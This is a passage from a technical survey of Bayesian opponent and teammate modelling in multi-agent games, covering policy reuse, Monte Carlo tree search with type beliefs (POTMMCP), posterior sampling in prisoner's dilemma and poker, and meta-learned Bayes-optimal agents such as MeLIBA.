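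At q = 0.2, the average value is 33.6 for cooperating and 33.44 for defecting. If the other player is a cooperator, which has probability 0.2, defecting is worth 50. Discovering this would gain 16.4 points over the average for cooperating, so defecting gets a bonus of 0.2 × 16.4 = 3.28. If the other player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating is worth only 30, which is 3.44 less than the average for defecting, so cooperating gets a bonus of 0.8 × 3.44 = 2.75. Adding each bonus to its average gives 36.72 for defecting and 36.35 for cooperating, so the agent defects, which tests the other player.

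This agent begins testing at q = 0.032, close to the exact threshold of 0.037. But the bonus doesn't account for the response already on its way. At q = 0.2, the agent defects again in round two and earns 32.22, less than the optimal 33.08 but more than the 30 from QMDP. At q = 0.08, the second defection makes testing worse than always cooperating, with earnings of 29.5 instead of 30.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also tried the second method in games with several states. In one, two players had to choose the same action repeatedly to reach a reward of 10, while a different joint action gave 2 immediately and sent them back to the start. Each player's action had the opposite effect 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, the method found the optimal policy in 7 of 30 runs. The general-purpose learner WoLF-PHC rarely even reached the state with the large reward. With γ = 0.75, the method succeeded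 in 3 runs and WoLF-PHC in 2.

In these games the method took about 0.15 milliseconds to choose an action, 8 to 24 times as long as WoLF-PHC. The one-step method was slower still. In the repeated games it took up to 25 times as long as the second method, though it still needed only half a millisecond per decision.

### Choosing from a library of responses

An agent can avoid planning during play altogether if it has prepared its policies in advance. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, describe an agent with a library of policies and a set of types of task it has met before. It has recorded how well each policy did on each type. When a new task arrives, it selects one policy, follows it for a whole episode and receives a signal σ, such as the total reward. It then updates its belief about the type τ:

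$$b_t(\tau)\;\propto\;P(\sigma_t\mid\tau,\pi_t)\,b_{t-1}(\tau)$$

Here π_t is the policy used in episode t. A single trial gives evidence about the whole library, because each type comes with predictions for every policy.

Rosman and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot golfer that can't judge distances. It has four clubs and three shots, and it has experience of holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. On a 179-yard hole, it tries its longest club and sees only that the ball went 20 to 50 yards too far. This result best fits the 170-yard hole, so the robot correctly switches to the club that averages 180 yards.

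The belief alone does not determine which policy to try next. Always using the policy with the highest expected return might never produce the evidence the agent needs. Rosman and colleagues compared six rules that add exploration in a simulated wildlife reserve, where a drone had to find poachers at one of 68 locations. Flights to hilltops gave weak information about a wide area.

The fastest rule was what they call expected improvement, which picks the policy most likely to beat the best current estimate by any amount. Three other rules settled on an answer in about 15 episodes, about a quarter of the number needed to try every location. Two more had not settled within 50 episodes, including one that picked a random policy 30 per cent of the time. These averages cover only ten tasks. In a separate comparison over 50 tasks, expected improvement also beat a standard bandit algorithm, which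 learned about only one policy from each trial.

Rosman and colleagues measure regret against the best policy in the library, so an agent can have no regret and still be far from a best response. The agent also can't change policy in the middle of an episode. In the earlier three-round prisoner's dilemma, if the library contains only "cooperate, cooperate, defect" and "always defect", which are best responses to the two types, the agent can earn at most 7.0 in the first game. The policy that adapts after round one earns 7.4. Adding that policy to the library removes the loss, but the designer has to know to include it.

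Later researchers applied policy reuse to opponents instead of tasks. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) tested it in a simple soccer game on a 7-by-7 grid. The opponent had six hand-written policies, and the agent had learned a response to each. The agent won 99.4 per cent of games when the opponent switched among these policies at random, but only 49.8 per cent when the opponent used policy reuse too, because the opponent types the agent considered did not include one that was also choosing responses.

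A fixed library also failed when the opponent switched to a policy outside it. BPR+, an extended version, can detect an unfamiliar policy and learn a response to it, but assumes that the opponent keeps the same policy while BPR+ learns. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) also keeps a fixed set of responses, and detects switches from a running estimate of the prediction error, without storing past observations. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) applies the library approach to opponents of unknown rationality. Each policy in a level-k library is a response to the policy one level below it, so the agent has to work out how many levels of reasoning its opponent uses.

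## How do sampling methods handle large problems?

A sampling method plans during play instead of relying on a library of prepared responses, but it samples only a few thousand random futures. Monte Carlo tree search uses these samples to approximate the Bellman equation over beliefs. Posterior sampling avoids that equation by drawing one type from the belief and playing a best response to it.

### Building a search tree from samples

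In many large games the agent can't see everything that matters. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) uses a pursuit game in which an evader has to reach a safe location before a pursuer sees it. The evader knows where the pursuer started, and then gets six bits of information per step: whether there is a wall on each of its four sides, whether it can see the pursuer, and whether it can hear the pursuer. It has to estimate where the pursuer is, which policy the pursuer follows, and what the pursuer has seen and heard, because the pursuer's policy responds to those observations.

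The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the game, so the agent stores only a sample of them. Each sampled combination, called a particle, is one complete guess, such as "the pursuer is in the north corridor, follows policy 2 and heard a noise two steps ago". If 200 of 1,000 particles contain policy 2, the agent assigns policy 2 a probability of 0.2.

The best-known planner of this kind is POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010 for problems with a single decision-maker. Schwartz and colleagues extend it to unknown types. Before each real move, the planner repeats four steps until its time runs out:

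1. Draw a particle at random. It fixes the state, the other agent's type and the other agent's hidden history for this simulation.
2. Play the game forward. The planner picks the agent's actions, the drawn type picks the other agent's, and a simulator of the game supplies the next state, the rewards and what each side observes.
3. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate the return from there on, for example by playing random moves to the end.
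4. Go back along the path and add the return to the running average of every action taken.

The agent then makes the move it tried most often in simulation. When the real observation arrives, the planner keeps the particles from the branch with that move and observation, and discards the rest of the tree.

In step 2 the planner has to divide its simulations between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. The usual rule, called UCB, picks the action with the highest

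$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

where Q(h, a) is the average return of action a after history h, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, and N(h, a) is the number that then tried a. The constant c sets how much the planner explores. This exploration takes place only in simulation, so it uses up computing time but no reward.

The search accounts for future learning because its tree branches on what the agent would see, while the type in each particle stays hidden from the simulated agent. In the test for an unconditional cooperator at q = 0.2, about 200 of 1,000 particles are cooperators and 800 are tit-for-tat players. After a simulated defection, the two kinds reach different branches as soon as the other player responds. Only cooperators reach the branch where the other player keeps cooperating, so the search finds that defecting is the better move there. Averaging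 the simulated returns then includes the value of the test in the estimate for the first move, whereas QMDP leaves that value out.

### What a simulation costs and where particles fail

An exact planner needs a prediction from every type at every history it considers. A simulation uses only the type in its particle, so it takes as long with 1,000 types as with two. It also needs no Bayesian updates. Oliehoek and Amato (2014) explain in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty* that POMCP draws the hidden state once per simulation, at the root of the tree, and the particles that pass through each node gradually build up the belief there.

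Some planners instead move a whole set of particles forward at each step. According to *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), this takes J simulator calls per point in the tree for J particles, while following one state at a time takes a constant number. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) notes that a fixed set of particles does not become more accurate with more planning time, whereas POMCP adds a particle each time it visits a point in the tree.

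More types make the belief harder to represent. In a sample of 100 particles, a type with probability 0.01 has more than a one-in-three chance of getting none. The planner then ignores that type and can't recover it later if it only copies and extends the particles it already has.

Sampling error also shrinks slowly. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) gives the standard rate of 1/√N, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many simulations. In the test for a cooperator, the agent should defect if q is above 0.037. If q is really 0.05 and the agent draws 100 particles, about a quarter of the time it gets three or fewer cooperators, and the exact plan for those particles is to cooperate forever. That mistake loses only about 0.25 points, because the two plans are worth nearly the same so close to the threshold. Missing a rare type that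 punishes severely, such as a grim trigger, can lose many more points.

Particles also run out during play. If the real observation had a probability of 1 per cent, only about 20 of 2,000 particles simulated with the same action will match it. The planner can add particles by rejection sampling: it simulates the last step again from earlier particles and keeps the results that match the real observation. At this probability, each new particle would take about 100 attempts. If no particle can produce the observation, for instance because the other agent's policy is not on the list, the attempts may never succeed.

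### POTMMCP and its meta-policy

Plain tree search spends much of its time on bad moves. Schwartz and colleagues' planner, POTMMCP (Partially Observable Type-based Meta Monte-Carlo Planning), starts with suggestions of which moves to try. It gets these from the list of types, rather than from a network trained for the purpose, as chess and Go programs do. The method assumes that the types are complete policies, and that the agent can either play them itself or has a matching set of its own.

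Before play, the designer runs every policy available to the agent against every type, for 1,000 simulated games per pair, and records the average payoffs U in a table. The table defines a meta-policy, which gives the probability of using policy π against type θ:

$$\sigma(\pi\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(U(\pi,\theta)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\pi'}\exp\big(U(\pi',\theta)/\tau\big)}$$

Raising the temperature τ shifts probability from the policy with the highest payoff towards an even spread. Schwartz and colleagues mostly use τ = 0.25. If three policies average 1, 0.75 and 0 against some type, the meta-policy uses them with probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Schwartz and colleagues avoid always using the top policy because the table measures performance from the start of a game, and another policy may be better halfway through. When the designer adds a type, they only need to compute the new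 payoffs and don't have to retrain anything.

Each simulation draws a particle and then draws a policy for the agent from σ, given the particle's type. That policy has two uses. If it comes with a value estimate, as trained networks usually do, the estimate replaces the random moves in step 3. Its action probabilities also go into an average P(a | h), which guides the choice of moves in step 2 through a rule called PUCT:

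$$Q(h,a)+c\left[(1-\lambda)\,P(a\mid h)+\frac{\lambda}{|A|}\right]\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

|A| is the number of actions. The bonus is larger for actions that the suggested policies favour, and it shrinks as the planner tries them. The λ term gives every action a minimum share. In the experiments, λ was 0.5 and c was 1.25, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With five actions, a move that none of the suggested policies would ever make still gets its first trial within roughly 80 simulations.

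Earlier programs that used PUCT computed P once, when they added a point to the tree. POTMMCP updates it on every visit, because a new point has only one particle and therefore a poor estimate of the type. With more visits, P approaches

$$\sum_{\theta}b(\theta\mid h)\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi\mid\theta)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

which is the average suggestion, weighted by the belief. The value estimates at the edge of the tree share a weakness with QMDP, since each comes from a policy chosen as if the agent knew the type. The search itself has to find the value of learning the type, so depth matters.

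Schwartz and colleagues prove that POTMMCP's estimate of the optimal value converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small error from ignoring rewards far in the future. They use the standard conversion of the game to a POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the other agents' histories, and show that simulations started from sampled particles produce the same distribution of histories as that POMDP. Silver and Veness's convergence proof for POMCP therefore applies, provided that every action has positive weight in the PUCT rule and the exploration constant c is large enough. In the experiments, the planner ignored only rewards more than 458 steps away, which excluded none because no game lasted longer than 100 steps.

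The theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, so it gives no guarantee about the plan found after 20 seconds. The proof also assumes that the simulations' starting points are drawn from the exact belief. With a fixed set of particles, more simulations lead to the best plan for those particles, which may be poor for the true belief.

### Results on large games

Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP in three kinds of grid game, using neural networks as the types. In the first two games, the first network had trained against random moves, and each later network had trained against the one before it. In the third, each team of identical networks had learned to play together.

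| Game | Task | States | Types in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Reach a destination without crashing | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 4 |
| Pursuit–evasion | Reach safety unseen, or spot the evader | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 4 |
| Predator–prey, two predators | Catch prey that neither can catch alone | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 |
| Predator–prey, four predators | Catch prey that takes three to catch | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 |

The planners had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per move, with 100 particles for each second of search time. Schwartz and colleagues mainly compared POTMMCP with I-POMCP-PF, an earlier tree search that uses the UCB rule. I-POMCP-PF had been tested only with a single known type, so they adapted it to handle several. Given the same time, POTMMCP got higher returns in every game. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 moves ahead, and I-POMCP-PF about 5. The extra depth mattered most for the evader, whose early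 choice of route affects its chances much later.

Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the meta-policy with PUCT. When Schwartz and colleagues gave the meta-policy's value estimates to I-POMCP-PF, it did worse than with random moves. The estimated values of good and bad actions often differed by only about 1 per cent, and random variation between simulations hid the difference. PUCT also directs simulations to the actions the meta-policy suggests, so it depends less on those small differences. A single well-chosen policy from the list could guide the search about as well as the meta-policy, but a badly chosen one was often much worse. There was no obvious way to tell beforehand which policies would work well.

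In two of the games POTMMCP matched a baseline called "Best-Response", but this does not show that it reached the Bayes-optimal value. The baseline knows the other agent's type in advance, which can raise its score above the Bayes-optimal value, but it can only use the policies on the list, which may all be worse than a true best response. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, the Bayes-optimal value is 7.4. A baseline that knows the type scores 7.8 if its list contains a best response to each type, and 5.4 if the list contains only "always defect". An optimal planner would therefore score below the first baseline, and a planner that only matched the second would be below the optimum.

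With 15 policies in the driving and pursuit games, POTMMCP still did better than the meta-policy without search, and it improved with planning time. With 0.1 seconds of planning, it had only about ten particles, too few to represent all 15 types at once. Schwartz and colleagues point out that similar types can share particles in practice, because a plan that works against one often works against the others. These results don't show how the method would do with thousands of types.

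Performance dropped significantly when the other agents used policies that were not on the list, though POTMMCP still outperformed I-POMCP-PF. The new policies came from the same training method with a different random seed, so agents from another source could be even harder to play against.

### Searching without a list of types

Oliehoek and Amato use tree search without a list of complete policies. Their agent counts how often each situation, which includes the other agent's internal state, leads to each next situation and observation. Since it can't see that state, it keeps a belief over possible sets of counts. Drawing from the counts at every simulated step is slow, so their planner draws one complete model of the game and the other agent at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. They prove that the planner still converges to a nearly optimal value.

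The planner was tested on small problems. In one, two agents listened for a tiger behind one of two doors. The planner came close to the best possible value of −0.28 within 250 episodes, although it did not know that its partner would only listen. In another, the planner had to find its partner on a 2-by-2 grid and stay in the same square. It improved but was still well below the best possible value of 1.94 after 250 episodes.

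They also derive a bound for an agent whose model of the other agent is slightly wrong. If no action probability is off by more than ε, the long-run value of any fixed plan changes by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,|A_j|\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where |A_j| is the number of actions the other agent has and R_max is the largest reward. With ε = 0.01, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 5, the bound is 9 points out of a possible 50. Oliehoek and Amato treat this as a bound on the loss from responding to the wrong policy, but that loss can be twice as large, because the error can make the chosen plan look better and the best plan look worse. The bound shows that small errors do limited damage, but it is too loose to say how accurate a list of types needs to be.

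### Later planners

Later planners have extended parts of POTMMCP, but none of those described here is a direct replacement. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) also combines beliefs with PUCT, but the hidden part is each player's goal. It searches in several rounds, each using a set of goals drawn from the belief. Zhu and Lin's route-planning games were far larger, but every agent could see all the positions. There, PUCT gave shorter average paths than a UCB-type rule in all 13 comparisons, by at most 12 per cent. The suggestions PUCT used came from equilibrium plans, which assume that the other agents follow the same plan, so it is not surprising that PUCT helped less than in POTMMCP.

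The program Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of its pieces. It searches by drawing possible positions from a trained belief network and simulating play from them. This method handles hidden information well, but the network's beliefs are based on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos itself. The search therefore estimates the same values whoever the opponent is, and so doesn't adapt to an unknown type. *RecBayes* (2025) is designed to identify unfamiliar teams in large, partly hidden environments, using a recurrent method that never needs to observe the full state or the teammates' actions.

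### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is much simpler than tree search. The agent draws a type at random according to its belief, plays a best response to that type, updates the belief and draws again. It therefore has to solve the game against only one known type at a time. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933.

The random draws make the agent explore, since it sometimes acts on types it thinks unlikely. But how much it explores depends only on its belief, not on how much reward the information would bring or how much the agent would give up to get it. The two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma show the consequences. The other player is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.2, and otherwise either a tit-for-tat player or a grim trigger. The agent draws a new type every round, with γ = 0.9.

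Until the agent defects, both types cooperate and the belief stays at 0.2. In each round the agent therefore cooperates with probability 0.8 and defects with probability 0.2. If D is its expected return from the round of its first defection onwards, its expected return V against a given type satisfies

$$V=0.8\,(3+0.9V)+0.2D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{2.4+0.2D}{0.28}$$

Against a tit-for-tat player, the agent makes a new draw in the round after it defects, before it sees the response. It cooperates with probability 0.8, which is worth 27 from that round on, or defects again, which is worth 25.3. This gives D = 5 + 0.9 × 26.66 = 28.99 and V = 29.28. The same calculation for the cooperator gives D = 48.56 and V = 43.26. Weighting the two values of V by the prior gives an expected return of 32.08, one point below the optimum of 33.08.

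In the grim-trigger game, defecting is the best response to both types once the agent has defected. D is then 50 and V is 44.29 against the cooperator, while D is 14 and V is 18.57 against the grim trigger. The expected return is 23.71, compared with 30 for an agent that always cooperates.

| Method at q = 0.2 | Cooperator or tit-for-tat | Cooperator or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 33.08 | 30 |
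| Best response to the most probable type | 30 | 30 |
| QMDP | 30 | 30 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw every round | 32.08 | 23.71 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw only after new evidence | 30.44 | 28.24 |

The agent explores the same way in both games, but only tit-for-tat forgives a defection. While the agent cooperates, it sees nothing that could lower the probability it assigns to the other player being the cooperator. It therefore keeps a 20 per cent chance of defecting in every round and has an 89 per cent chance of defecting at least once in the first ten. The last row of the table shows an agent that keeps its first draw until it sees something informative. This agent has a 20 per cent chance of defecting at the start and otherwise never defects, so it does less damage in the second game but finds fewer cooperators in the first.

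The contrast between the two games is larger when the agent values future rewards more. With γ = 0.99 and a new draw every round, posterior sampling earns 337.1 of a possible 338.8 in the tit-for-tat game, but only 187.7 of a possible 300 in the grim-trigger game.

Posterior sampling can also explore too little. It always plays a best response to some type, so it never takes an action that is useful only for the information it provides. In the twenty-questions problem, the best response to a known type is to name it without probing. A posterior sampler therefore names a type at once. With four equally likely types, it is right a quarter of the time, even though two free probes would have identified the type.

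POTMMCP starts its search from almost the same rule as posterior sampling. If the meta-policy always picks the policy with the highest payoff, P(a | h) approaches the probability that a posterior sampler with the same list of policies would choose a. The search can then move away from that choice where simulations show that a probe increases the payoff or that a defection is ruinous.

### Bayes' Bluff

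Poker gives a more realistic test. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, compared three ways of responding to a belief about an opponent:

- the Bayesian best response, which maximises expected winnings against the whole belief
- a best response to the most probable strategy
- posterior sampling

Before each match, they drew 1,000 strategies from the prior to serve, in effect, as the types, and they updated the probability of each strategy after every hand.

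When both players show their cards, the probability of a hand under a strategy is proportional to the product of the action probabilities for the cards the opponent held. When somebody folds, the agent doesn't see the opponent's cards and has to add up this product over all the cards the opponent might have had. Suppose an honest player raises only with a strong card, a bluffer always raises, and strong and weak cards are equally likely. If the opponent raises and the agent folds, the odds that the opponent is a bluffer double. If the agent instead calls and sees a weak card, it knows the opponent is a bluffer.

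All three methods choose a response at the start of a hand and keep it until the hand ends. The "Bayesian best response" is therefore optimal for the next hand but not for the whole match, because it is chosen without counting the value of what the agent could learn for later hands. An agent using it would not call a bet at a loss just to find out whether the opponent bluffs.

Most of the tests used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Southey and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 matches of 200 hands. Against opponents drawn from the prior, all three methods did well and won similar amounts. The winning rates of posterior sampling and the most-probable-strategy method settled within the first ten hands, while that of the Bayesian best response was more erratic and took longer to settle. All three clearly outperformed Vexbot, a leading opponent-modelling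 program that estimates the opponent's behaviour from observed frequencies.

Against an opponent that played a Nash equilibrium, one of the 1,000 strategies dominated the belief in fewer than 20 hands. From then on, the three methods were almost the same, since they had practically only one strategy left to respond to. Vexbot did slightly worse. It could come to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand, and then it folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected this prediction.

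The Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the other two methods against Vexbot, which adapts during play. Southey and colleagues suggest that the agent's belief was slow to settle on one strategy, so the agent was responding to several conflicting strategies at once. They caution against drawing conclusions from this match, because all the methods assumed an opponent that never changes.

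Full Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, so a player almost never meets the same situation twice. The prior therefore has to treat a bluff in one hand as evidence about bluffing in others. An expert defined the prior using ten numbers that describe a strategy, including how often the opponent bluffs compared with optimal play. Southey and colleagues tested only posterior sampling in this game, over 280 matches against opponents drawn from the prior. It won about as much as the poker program Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match.

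These experiments are weak evidence about which of the three rules is best in general. The belief often collapsed too quickly for the rules to differ. The opponents drawn from the prior also did not react to what the agent had done in earlier hands, so no single hand could provoke the permanent retaliation that makes posterior sampling fail against a grim trigger. A later paper, *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), also computed the exact response in a simplified game. It found the sampled Bayesian best response better than the other two rules, according to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025). The 2016 paper also found that none of the methods improved with more observations when the opponent's cards stayed hidden. Their advantage over equilibrium play came from the prior.

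Like the list of two driver types, a sampled set of strategies can mislead the agent permanently. In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors example, the three sampled strategies play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which is an equal mixture of all three sampled strategies, the agent's belief still settles on the first one.

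With the same samples, the error loses the agent points against an opponent that plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), an equal mixture of the second and third strategies. The typical probability that a sampled strategy gives to each observed move is 0.303 for the first strategy, 0.285 for the second and 0.297 for the third. These small differences compound over the rounds, so the agent becomes nearly certain of the first strategy, the only one not in the mixture. It then plays scissors in every round, expecting to win 0.2 points per round. It loses 0.1 per round on average, while paper would have won 0.1.

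A larger sample makes such errors less likely, because one of the sampled strategies will probably be close to the opponent's true strategy, but the sample size needed grows quickly with the size of the game. Ganzfried's alternative searches the whole continuous space of strategies for the most probable one, which is an efficiently solvable convex optimisation problem. Its estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy if that strategy is fixed and the observations are informative enough. But like any single best estimate, it leaves out the agent's remaining uncertainty.

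## Can a neural network learn Bayes-optimal play?

Tree search and posterior sampling do most of their computing during play. A designer can instead train a neural network beforehand, having it play many games against opponents drawn from the prior and adjusting it to raise its average return. The network needs a memory so that its actions can depend on what has happened in the game, but the designer doesn't have to program Bayes' rule into it. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning because training produces a policy that learns within each game.

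### Why training for the average return works

Write w for the network's weights and π_w for the policy they produce. The average return over N training games is

$$\hat J(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}G(\pi_w,\theta_n),\qquad \theta_n\sim P$$

where θ_n is the opponent in game n, drawn from the prior P, and G is the discounted return in that game. As N grows, this average approaches the expected return under the prior, which is exactly what a Bayes-optimal policy maximises. So if some choice of weights gives a Bayes-optimal policy, and training finds the weights with the highest expected return, the trained policy is Bayes-optimal.

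The same reasoning applies to prediction, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version. Suppose the network predicts the next observation and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Aitchison proved in 1975 that the network gets the highest expected score by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by the current belief.

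A network can learn this average from frequencies alone, without using Bayes' rule or being given the two driver types. Half of the training drivers yield with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Half of the training games then start with a yield, and 34 per cent start with two. Among drivers who have yielded once, 68 per cent yield again, so the network scores best by predicting 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because the belief in "courteous" rises to 0.8 after the first yield, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

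In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make the general argument that the trained memory keeps a summary of the evidence sufficient for acting well, as a belief does. Each move then takes one pass through the network, however many types the prior contains.

Binz and colleagues point out that training needs only samples, so it works even if nobody can write down the prior or the likelihood. Records of past behaviour are enough to train a network to predict, but a network learning to play needs opponents that respond to it, since a recording can't show how a driver would have reacted to a move that nobody made. The training opponents also serve as the prior, so a designer who wants a different prior has to train the network again.

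*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the argument on 14 tasks simple enough to solve exactly. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on games of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal solutions.

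Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the statistics that an exact Bayesian agent would keep. They could reproduce a network's outputs well from the Bayesian agent's computations, but they reproduced the Bayesian agent's outputs less accurately from the network's computations. They suspect that the networks store more information than necessary. For example, an exact agent treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence about a coin, while a network may store them differently.

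The results on bandit tasks are good evidence that training can find Bayes-optimal behaviour in small problems. These tasks require exploration, but a slot machine does not react to being tested, so the results do not show whether training can also find Bayes-optimal behaviour against an opponent who does.

### What goes wrong in practice

Training moves the computation to before the game, but the hard games from the complexity proofs remain hard. For the hardest ones, training would miss the optimum unless the network or the training time were impractically large. Mikulik and colleagues state that their result requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that converges to it. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees this convergence.

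A network with too little memory fails the first condition. If it receives only the latest encounter with a driver, it predicts 0.68 after every yield. After a hundred yields in a row it still predicts 0.68, while a network with a full memory would predict almost 0.8. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the memory with a window of recent steps and found that short windows badly impaired performance. A window as long as the whole game almost removed the problem in some tasks but not in others.

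Training can get stuck in a local optimum even when the network is large enough. In the test for an unconditional cooperator at q = 0.2, defecting once raises the return only if the agent uses the other player's response. Suppose a network has so far learned only to cooperate. If it starts to defect once but ignores the response, its return falls from 30 to 29.84. If it changes only what it would do after a defection, its return stays the same, because it never defects. Neither change helps without the other, so training by small improvements may find neither. A common remedy is a bonus for varied actions during training, which Mikulik and colleagues used in their bandit tasks. The network then encounters some responses to defection and may learn to use them.

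Training may also include too few opponents. The network then learns the best policy for those opponents, which may perform poorly on average over the prior they were drawn from. With enough memory, it can recognise individual training opponents by accidental habits that new opponents don't share.

A standard statistical bound can be used to estimate how many opponents the sample might need. For a ten-round game with two actions each, about 36,000 are enough to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that every policy's average return on the sample differs from its true value by at most a tenth of the possible range. For twenty rounds, the number rises to about 36 million because there are many more policies. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (2021) starts from a bound of this kind and improves on it with regularization,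 a penalty that stops the policy from fitting the sample too closely.

Rimon and Tamar (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, instead estimate the distribution behind the sampled tasks, treating each one as evidence that similar tasks are also likely, and then train on the estimated distribution. Their bounds depend on the number of dimensions along which the tasks vary, rather than on the number of states and actions. The method should therefore suit opponents that differ in only a few parameters, such as reaction time and braking. The limited number of training tasks is a less serious problem if the designer has a program that generates opponents, because every training game can use a new one.

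### MeLIBA

Zintgraf and colleagues applied meta-learning to interaction with unknown agents in 2021. Their method, MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), trains one part of a neural network to form an approximate belief about the other agent and another part to act on that belief.

The belief concerns two hidden variables. The permanent variable m represents what stays the same throughout the game, such as how many friendly moves the other agent requires before it returns the favour. The temporary variable m_t represents what changes, such as how many friendly moves it has counted so far. An encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution q over both variables. During training, a decoder uses values drawn from q to predict the other agent's future actions. In a slightly simplified form, the two parts learn by maximising

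$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m,m_t\mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\text{future actions}\mid m,m_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the belief has changed since the previous step, so the second term discourages changes that don't improve the predictions. This is a variational objective, a lower bound used in place of the log probability of the future actions because that probability is too hard to compute.

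The learned belief may not be close to the exact posterior. The objective scores each value drawn from the belief separately, so it can favour a narrow belief around a compromise over one spread across the true possibilities. For example, before any evidence about a driver, a belief concentrated on "yields half the time" scores −0.69 per predicted action on average, while an even split between the two true types scores −0.92. The KL term works against this, but Zintgraf and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.05.

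The policy receives the mean and variance of q rather than a sample from it. A sample of "cooperator" looks the same whether the agent is 20 or 99 per cent sure that the other player is a cooperator, although it may be better to test the other player in the first case and exploit it in the second. With the whole belief as input, the policy can learn to distinguish these cases. Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy on the return with a standard reinforcement learning method and trained the encoder only on the prediction objective.

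The experiments compared MeLIBA with three alternatives. RL² is a network with memory that learns from the return alone. LIOM, an earlier method for modelling opponents, has no temporary variable, and its policy receives a sample from the belief. The third is an "average" policy that can't adapt.

The first test was 13 rounds of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and −1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. There are three types of opponent, which swerve after the agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row. The Bayes-optimal agent swerves until the opponent does, which reveals the opponent's type, and from then on goes straight whenever the opponent is about to swerve. MeLIBA and RL² both learned this strategy quickly.

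However, the game is an easy test of exploration. If the opponent keeps swerving for as long as the agent does, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 49, 33 or 25 points against the three types, which is as much as an agent that knew the type in advance could earn. Each cycle of exploitation takes two, three or four rounds, all of which divide evenly into 12, so the thirteenth round is left over for identifying the type. MeLIBA and RL² learned to count and remember, but they did not have to give up any reward for information.

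LIOM did poorly in Chicken. MeLIBA without its temporary variable also failed to solve the game but did much better, so LIOM's random draws were probably part of the problem. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the draws made training unstable. This is a weaker reason to avoid draws than the theoretical one, which is that a draw hides the agent's uncertainty.

In the second test, two agents collected coloured coins on a 10-by-10 grid and carried them to matching banks, with 1 point for each correct delivery. The partner preferred one of two colours or alternated between them. Over 100 steps, MeLIBA averaged 10.1, LIOM 10.2, MeLIBA without the temporary variable 10.0, RL² 7.7 and the average policy 1.3. Draws did not lower the score here, perhaps because the agent could learn the partner's preference just by watching. RL² had a memory and could in principle have learned the same behaviour,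 so it probably scored lower because its training failed to find it. Learning to predict the partner's actions seems to have given the other methods a clearer signal than the reward did.

Each experiment had only three scripted types, which were the same in training and testing. MeLIBA therefore showed that training a belief together with a policy can work, but not that it works with a broad prior or unfamiliar agents.

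### Learning to infer co-players

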